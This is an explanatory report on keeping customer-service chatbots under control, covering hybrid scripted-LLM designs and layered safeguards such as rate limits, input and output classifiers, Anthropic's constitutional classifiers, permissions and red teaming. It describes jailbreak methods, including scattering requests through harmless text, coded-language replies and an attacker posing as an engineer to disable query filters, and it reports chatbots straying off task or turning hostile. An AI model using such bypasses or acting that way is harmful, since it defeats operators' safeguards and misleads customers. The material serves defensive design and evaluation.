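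The researchers tested CoDial on STAR, a collection of conversations in which people played the assistant by following set flows for 24 tasks. CoDial chose the same action as the human assistant in 60.1% of cases. This fell to 47.0% when the researchers removed the if-then rules and let the model choose. Giving the program better slot values raised the original figure only from 60.1% to 62.9%. Some of the remaining disagreement may be because the people playing the assistant had no set rules for when to use a fallback.

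The language model picked about a quarter of CoDial's actions, all of them when the rules had produced none. Its F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken choices into a number out of 100, was 51.4 for these fallback actions, compared with 96.3 for recognising greetings and similar messages. CoDial is thus weak on messages its rules don't cover, and a probing user sends many of those. The damage is limited if every action the model can pick sends an approved reply. Calls to outside functions are riskier, and only 74.9% of CoDial's were correct, so a refund function should check the claim again before it pays.

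Shayanfar and colleagues also asked three people to compare CoDial with an older system, SAM, on 50 turns. They rated CoDial easier to understand, giving it 4.27 out of 5 and SAM 2.46. Three people are too few to show how well most designers would handle CoDial. The tests included no hostile users, and the researchers left input and output filters to future work.

### Rewording, with a bypass

Trainee counsellors for a children's helpline practise on Lilobot, a simulated child who has been bullied at school. Rules track the child's beliefs and goals. If a trainee asks how the bullying feels, for example, the child's trust in the trainee rises. In the original version, the child then gives one of four prewritten replies. Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025), in *Controlled Yet Natural*, added a language model that matches the trainee's message to an intent and writes a new reply in the style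 of those four. If no intent matches, a "bypass" lets the model write as the child without example replies.

In the first study, four people assessed samples of both versions. The model recognised all 14 intents in 12 test messages, while the rule-based version recognised 12 intents and the human coders recognised a median of 13. On a seven-point scale, the model's replies averaged 6.30 and the prewritten ones 6.28.

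In the second study, 37 adults recruited online played the counsellor for 15 minutes with each version, in random order. Twenty-six preferred the hybrid. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average attitude score was 0.86 for the hybrid and 0.13 for the rule-based version, but engagement differed little (2.01 and 1.84). The model took 15 to 25 seconds to reply, and the researchers slowed the rule-based version to match, so speed does not explain the preference.

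Al Owayyed and colleagues conclude that the hybrid maintained pedagogical control. But they measured participants' impressions, not whether the conversations followed the training method or whether anyone learned more. No participant was asked to misuse the simulated child. Someone doing so would probably type unexpected things, and many of the child's replies would then come from the bypass, the least controlled part of the system. NeMo Guardrails has the same problem when continuation is on.

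Rules can also specify the style of a reply instead of its content. In *Conversational Control with Ontologies for Large Language Models*, Gendron, Guibon and d'Aquin (2026) use rules to choose how difficult the English of the next reply should be, and train models to write at that level. The rules always select the right level, but the replies have to be measured to find out whether the model writes at it. This method steers the model without restricting what the reply can contain.

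### A limited number of free replies

Sharma, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid LLM-Embedded Dialogue Agents for Learner Reflection*, gave a model a smaller share of the writing. Their chatbot asked children at a robotics camp a fixed series of questions about their goals and plans. The model judged whether each typed answer was relevant and detailed enough, and wrote a follow-up question if it wasn't. The script moved on once an answer was good enough or after three follow-up questions.

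Under this rule, a parcel chatbot with ten open questions could send at most 30 unapproved sentences in a conversation. That gives a customer fewer chances to manipulate it, but the chatbot can promise £500 in one sentence, and the customer can always start a new conversation.

Nine children aged 9 to 13 used the chatbot for about six minutes each and typed 88 free answers. (The researchers' detailed counts add up to 91, so one of the figures must be slightly wrong.) The researchers disagreed with the model's judgement in 13 cases, and in 12 of these the model had accepted an inadequate answer, such as "because". Only 9 of the model's 24 follow-up questions drew a fuller reply. The researchers blamed 4 of the 15 failures on the model misunderstanding the context and 11 on it misjudging the child's mood.

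One child had worked on the robot's hair and lashes, a normal part of the camp, and the chatbot told her that this did not seem to be about her work. Another child wrote "leave me alone", and the chatbot replied with a further question. The script had no exit for a child who wanted to stop, and the model was set up to ask for more detail. The study had no hostile participants, and researchers supervised the sessions.

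### Vendors return to fixed steps

Salesforce has also added scripted control to Agentforce, its AI agents for customer service. In October 2025, Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* reported that the new version included a language called Agent Script, which the company said would give "more determinism and more control". According to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, which relays a report by The Information, Salesforce was turning to rule-based automation because models ignored some instructions and strayed from their tasks when users asked distracting questions. "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago," said Sanjna Parulekar, a senior marketing executive. Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* reports that Salesforce called this account an oversimplification.

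Salesforce says in *The “Intern” in the Machine* that an agent it built to quiz its sales staff on new products drifted from its purpose as people used it. This account comes from a vendor and supports a product.

Salesforce claims on its product page, *Agent Script*, to guarantee that critical workflows follow exactly the same steps every time. The claim is plausible for the order of the steps, since ordinary code can fix that order. The guarantee would not cover what a model writes within a step, or cases where the model sends a message to the wrong workflow. Salesforce says in a technical guide that its design still uses the model's reasoning where a task needs judgement or interpretation.

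### What it costs to keep a script

A language model saves designers from listing every way of asking for a refund, but they still have to write the flows that set out what happens after each answer. CALM's banking assistant needed 14 flows and 47 slots, and Lilobot used more than 2,000 example messages. Automatic translation does not remove this work, as CoDial's F1 score was 51.9 with the original STAR flows and reached 58.5 only after the researchers revised them by hand.

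Large sets of rules are also hard to check. Chalkidis and colleagues say their graphs become difficult to understand and manage beyond 20 to 30 activities. This weakens one of the main arguments for a script, since a reviewer who can't follow the rules can't tell whether they are right.

Flows can be too rigid for customers who want several things at once. CoDial follows one flow at a time. On MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about bookings and travel, its success rate was 77.6% when the user had a single task, but 54.6% across all the conversations, most of which involved several tasks. CALM can pause one flow, run another and then return to the first.

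Finally, some sincere requests won't fit any flow. Suppose 400 of the parcel company's 10,000 monthly messages are like this, and passing one to staff costs £3. Handing over all 400 would cost £1,200 a month. If the model answered them instead and one reply in a hundred went badly wrong, it would send four bad replies a month. With these invented figures, using staff is cheaper if a bad reply costs the company more than £300 on average.

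A wrong answer about refunds could easily cost that much, but one about bubble wrap probably would not, so the company could send unmatched questions about money to staff and let the model answer the rest. But the model would also sort the messages, so a customer who wanted a free-form answer about refunds could try asking about bubble wrap first.

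## Which safeguards help when the model writes the reply?

If the parcel company lets a model answer the questions that fit no flow, some customers will ask it for £500. The company can add checks at several points. A limit on the account may stop a message before it reaches the model or any other check. A classifier can screen the messages that get through, and the model's own training may then make it refuse. Another classifier can screen the reply, and ordinary code can check any action the model requests. Staff or software can later review the whole conversation. These checks miss different things, and most of them also obstruct honest customers.

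### Limits on accounts and conversations

Requiring customers to log in and limiting how many messages each account can send slows down repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone limited to ten a day would need ten days to make 100 attempts, which give a 63% chance of at least one success. The delay helps mainly if somebody reviews accounts that collect many refusals. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) mentions detecting and banning malicious users as one such safeguard.

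Message limits work best against automated requests. If each account could send 50 messages a day, a coding tool would need about 67 accounts to send the parcel chatbot 100,000 requests a month. The limits don't stop a customer whose wording gets around the chatbot's restrictions on the first try, and they can cut off an honest customer with a complicated claim.

A cap on the length of each conversation is meant to stop users from gradually persuading the model. The best-known example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In February 2023, early users published long conversations in which it turned hostile or, in one with a New York Times reporter, declared its love. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model, and it limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 turns per day. It began to relax both limits within days. We can't tell from this episode how many bad replies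 the cap prevented, and users could get around the five-turn limit by starting a new conversation.

### Filtering incoming messages

An input classifier scores each message before the model receives it and blocks those that score above a threshold. Suppose the parcel company gets 100,000 messages, of which 1% are circumvention attempts. Its classifier blocks 95% of the attempts and 0.5% of the legitimate messages.

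| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 attempts | 950 | 50 |
| 99,000 legitimate messages | 495 | 98,505 |

About a third of the blocked messages are legitimate, even though the classifier rarely misjudges a message. If only 0.1% of messages were attempts, it would catch 95 attempts and block about 500 legitimate messages, so 84% of the messages it blocked would be legitimate. Raising the threshold blocks fewer legitimate messages but lets more attempts through.

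The 95% also applies to single messages, so if attempts are independent, a user who makes 14 has a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one past the filter. The model would still have to comply with that message.

An input classifier is weakest when the message looks harmless. A user may split a forbidden request into harmless pieces, which the model puts back together. A harmless question can also get a bad answer, as when Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares.

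### What refusal training adds

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of each layer of safeguards at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They wanted to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They worried most about the universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most questions in a field, because a non-expert building a weapon would need many correct answers in a row.

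Researchers tested a random tenth of the prompts that paid attackers had written against different layers of protection. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| Protection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

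Most attacks failed even on the unprotected model, probably because the attackers reworded the questions so heavily that the answers no longer contained what the graders were looking for. Refusal training helped only slightly against these prompts, which came from people trying to defeat the safeguards. It is still useful because a model without it would also answer everyone who simply asked.

### How Anthropic trained its classifiers

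The name comes from the "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, explaining the properties of household chemicals is on the permitted list, and purifying restricted chemicals is on the forbidden one. Anthropic turned the list into training data in four steps:

1. A model without refusal training wrote questions for each category, then answers to them.
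2. Software varied these texts by translating them, rewording them and adding known types of disguise.
3. Another model invented new attacks on the forbidden questions.
4. The researchers added a large stock of harmless text, to teach the classifiers what to leave alone.

They then trained two language models on the results as classifiers. The input classifier judges the user's whole message. The output classifier estimates, after every token of the reply, how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the software stops the reply once the estimate passes a threshold. The user can therefore read the reply as the model generates it, but will already have seen any words that appeared before the software stopped it.

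Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of the system and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours and submitting 113 reports. None of the reported methods got answers to all ten questions, even at half the usual detail, although nine got answers to more than six. One report had seemed to succeed because a software error displayed up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply. An operator therefore has to test the complete system as well as the classifier.

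The early version refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's public chatbot, far too much for real use. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. It needed 23.7% more computing than the model alone. In an automated test with new kinds of disguise, it let through fewer than 5% of attacks, compared with 86% for the model alone. The thousands of hours of human attacks tested the early version, while the low refusal rate was measured on the later one, so neither result applies to the other version.

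### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to get around the earlier system. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text, or have the model answer in coded language that an output classifier would miss if it read only the reply. Such disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with another. The large difference between the two suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

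Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the conversation before it. The safeguards then needed 50% more compute, so they added a first check that uses little compute, screens every exchange, and passes only suspicious ones to the classifier.

The final system uses a linear probe as its low-compute check. At each token, the probe multiplies numbers that the protected model has already computed by fixed weights and adds the results to get a score, z. Because it reuses those numbers, the probe needs almost no extra compute.

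Two replies may begin with the same harmless sentence before one goes on to describe a weapon. If every token of that reply is labelled harmful during training, the probe learns to give the shared sentence a 50% chance of being harmful. The researchers therefore averaged the score over 16 tokens and weighted each position's error in proportion to e^z̄, where z̄ is the averaged score. A position with z̄ = 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with z̄ = −3, so the probe incurs almost no penalty for scoring the opening as harmless.

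If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, and the software combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The combination works well partly because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes, while two separate classifiers made more similar ones. Safeguards in general also combine better when their mistakes differ. In the parcel company's example, an output check that catches 90% of all attempts would cut the 50 missed messages to five only if it also caught 90% of those 50. A disguise that gets past the input classifier may well get past the output check too.

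The table compares the designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the usual detail.

| Design | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
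| Cheap check, then expensive one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is large and convincing, but the gain in security is less certain because the counts are small. If the first and last designs were equally easy to break and the queries were independent, the last would still have done at least this well about 15% of the time. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. However, experts outside the paid programme found some for the third design, with considerable effort and automated tools.

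Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their table gives 0.073% for the earlier design, so refusals fell much less than that comparison suggests. The 0.05% includes refusals of any real attempts at misuse, so the rate of false refusals is at most 0.05%.

Message limits can also help, but less so when someone uses many accounts. At 50 messages a day, sending 198,000 queries would take almost eleven years from one account but only about four days from a thousand.

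### What outside testers found

Anthropic's researchers wrote both papers, so independent tests are especially important. By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, though this had become harder in some cases. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the safeguards on biological misuse in one leading system, and more than 7 hours in another released six months later.

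AISI's testers had more help than an ordinary attacker. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave them unreleased versions of its safeguards, models without guardrails and access to its internal safety monitors. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes finding attacks, reporting them and working with the developers to fix them. A method that worked in a test may therefore no longer work on the public version.

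*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), by the non-profit research group FAR.AI, compared four newer models. The group's software combined known types of attack in many ways and sent several hundred thousand prompts. The researchers estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a method that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 for a method that worked in every field tested and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was under $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, which put the estimated cost above $14,000.

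FAR.AI warns that its result is a floor and does not certify any model as secure. Its test recombined known methods, while AISI's experts also developed new ones, so the two results are compatible. Determined testers still get past the safeguards, but some models take far more effort than others. AISI found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and attributes the differences mostly to how much work the developer has put into safeguards. An operator that chooses a model only for its fluency may therefore get a very poorly protected one.

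### From weapons to refunds

A classifier trained to recognise weapons research will not flag a reply that promises the user £500. AISI found that protection was often much weaker against other kinds of misuse than against biological misuse, and that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

The parcel company could write its own constitution that permits explaining how to make a claim and forbids promising a payment. Its refusal rate would probably not be as low as 0.05%, because a large share of its customers may ask about refunds, whereas few users of a general chatbot discuss nerve agents. Even Anthropic's 2025 classifiers caused more noticeable false refusals on chemistry questions. AISI similarly suggests that misuse is easier to block when the subject has few innocent uses.

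A simple output rule may work better than a classifier for replies about money. Whenever a reply contains a currency sign or the word "refund", the software could replace it with an approved sentence. That would catch most promises of £500 but miss "we'll pay you back in full". It would also replace many correct answers, so the approved sentence has to be useful. Neither kind of output check can detect a wrong closing time for the depot unless it can look up the opening hours.

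### Rules in the prompt against a separate guardrail

Gao, Cumming and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware LLM Agents for Geospatial Data Retrieval*, tested safeguards on a chatbot much more like the parcel company's. It helps customers of SkyWatch, a satellite-image company, search for pictures by turning their requests into database queries. An attacker model tried for five turns to make the chatbot produce a harmful query, adopt an offensive tone or go off topic. Another model scored the result from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted 0.8 or more as a success.

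One study compared a chatbot without safety rules, one with rules in its system prompt, and one behind a separate guardrail that inspected messages before the chatbot received them. The system-prompt rules helped, and most attacks on that version scored zero, but a few succeeded completely. The guardrail stopped every attack.

Gao and colleagues nevertheless ran the rest of their tests without the guardrail because they found it "overly rigid". They give no false-refusal rate, so an operator can't tell how many legitimate customers the guardrail would wrongly block, and one that blocked every message would also have stopped every attack. The test was small and preliminary, with inexpensive models and mostly an inexpensive attacker, but it supports a separate guardrail as a stronger barrier than a system prompt. Better wording can sometimes narrow the gap, as the reminders in OffTopicEval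 did for several models.

The same test gives a little evidence on conversation caps. The earliest complete success came on the second turn for off-topic requests and on the fourth for harmful queries, so a Bing-style cap of five turns would not have prevented either. Gao and colleagues also report that attacks became more successful as conversations went on, but some rise was inevitable because they plotted the highest score so far, which can never fall.

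### Permissions

In rare cases, Gao and colleagues' attacker posed as an engineer and got the chatbot to add extra settings to a database query, which would have turned off filters and warnings and allowed 9,999 retries. The researchers had given the attacker the query format, which gave it an advantage. Software that accepts only a fixed list of settings, each within a fixed range, would have discarded these additions no matter how the attacker persuaded the chatbot.

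Permissions of this kind don't depend on recognising an attack. If the parcel chatbot's database connection can retrieve only the logged-in customer's parcels, no wording will get it to reveal a neighbour's address. If any refund above £20 needs approval from a manager's own account, a customer can't get one by claiming in the chat to be a manager.

Permissions do not stop the chatbot from promising money or taking a permitted action for a bad reason. If 1% of 10,000 customers a month talked it into a £20 refund they did not deserve, the company would lose £2,000 a month. A limit on each customer's total refunds would reduce the loss, whether a chatbot, a paper form or a fixed flow approved the payments.

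### Reviewing whole conversations

Some attempts to get around a chatbot's limits are visible only in a complete conversation, or in several conversations from one account. For example, a customer may ask about the refund policy, then about exceptions, then for a sentence he can show his bank. Each message looks ordinary, but a reviewer who reads them together may recognize the attempt. Reviewers may also find requests that the chatbot wrongly refused, such as a chef's question about his knives.

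Random sampling is a poor way to find rare attempts. In the parcel company's example, the filter let through 98,555 messages, of which 50 were attempts. A reviewer who read 1,000 of these at random would have only about a 40% chance of finding at least one. The company would do better to select conversations that mention money, contain several refusals or end in a refund. Reading all 1,445 blocked messages would take about 24 hours at a minute each, and would show which innocent wordings the filter keeps blocking.

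Staff review of conversations usually comes too late to help the first person who receives a bad reply. If someone then changes the safeguards, review can prevent a wording that gets past them from working for months. Staff also read what customers thought they were telling a machine, so the operator should tell customers at the start that staff may read their messages.

### Safeguards in mental-health chatbots

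*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* covers 21 studies from eleven countries and shows which of these safeguards developers report using in a field where mistakes can be fatal. Twelve of the chatbots relied on fine-tuning with selected material and nine on instructions in the prompt. Some used both, and fewer combined them with classifiers, fixed rules or answers from an approved library.

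The studies offered the least protection once people were using the chatbots. Most reported no human monitoring during use, and some offered little for a crisis beyond general advice to seek help elsewhere. Only two formally monitored adverse events, and none defined the term. One was the Woebot trial. In the other, on a chatbot called Therabot, clinicians supervised the replies and had to step in 13 times, for example to correct inappropriate medical advice.

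The review concludes that layered protection seemed to work better than simple designs. It cites HopeBot, which relied on prompts and answered simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance. That is a serious failure, but the studies did not compare layered and simple designs under the same conditions. Studies without monitoring could also have had failures that nobody recorded. Five studies excluded people with suicidal thoughts, which was sensible for a trial but leaves little evidence on how the chatbots respond to the people at greatest risk. The review also covers few commercial products, whose developers may use safeguards they have not published.

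### Testing before release

An operator can use red teaming to look for weaknesses before its customers find them. Many testers use ready-made sets of hostile prompts. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse such sets.

Twenty of them treated the work as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, and wanted to cover as much of it as possible with prompts that differed by more than a few words. The other two treated it more like detecting hate speech or contradictions, where the tester decides in advance what counts as a bad reply. Nineteen of the 22 tested only single messages, so a chatbot could pass all of their tests and still give a bad reply to a customer who asks for a little more each time.

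Fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews describe public research better than the private work of large companies. However, a small operator is most likely to find and use the public sets.

The result can also depend on the choice of questions. In Anthropic's 2025 programme, more than 30 reports contained answers to the easiest forbidden question with at least half the usual detail, but only four did so for the hardest. The parcel company would learn very little about refunds from questions about weapons. It needs tests for its own limits, including long conversations and false claims of authority. It also needs to test harmless requests that look suspicious, so that it counts false refusals as well as successful attacks. It should repeat the tests after every update, since DPD blamed an update for its chatbot's swearing and Cass added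 Tessa's generative feature in an update.

### How to decline

When a safeguard works, the customer still gets a reply, and its wording matters. Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, studied how chatbots should answer sexual harassment and insults. They condensed abusive messages from 600,000 customer conversations into 109 typical ones, sent these to a range of systems, from ELIZA to Alexa, and collected 2,441 replies in the summer of 2018. Then 472 people recruited online rated how acceptable the replies would be in a workplace, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

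| Reply | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.480 |
| No answer | 0.445 |
| Joke that does not encourage more | 0.429 |
| "I don't know" | 0.429 |
| Telling the user off | 0.423 |
| Flirting | 0.344 |
| Insulting the user back | 0.341 |

Polite refusal ranked highest in every age group, and raters over 45 strongly disliked jokes. The best reply also depended on the situation. After sexual demands, an evasive answer scored slightly higher than a polite refusal.

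The highest-rated system was Alley, a rule-based chatbot for language learners, which refused politely 31% of the time. Most systems that learned their replies from data did worse. The researchers trained one generative model on conversations with abusive words removed, yet 44% of its replies could still pass for flirting. Removing abusive words was not enough because an innocent phrase such as "tell me more" becomes flirtatious after a sexual remark. These systems are long out of date, and current models usually refuse far more competently.

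The raters judged how appropriate the replies looked, but they had not abused the chatbots themselves, so their preferences do not show which replies make an abusive user stop. Cercas Curry and Rieser planned to test that with real users.

Someone probing a chatbot can also learn from its refusals. If the parcel chatbot explains exactly which phrase triggered its filter, that person will avoid the phrase next time, but if it explains nothing, the chef with the knives can't tell what went wrong. A fixed sentence such as "I can't help with that here, but our staff can" is polite to both and keeps the trigger private. Adding a link to a person lets the chef get his answer.
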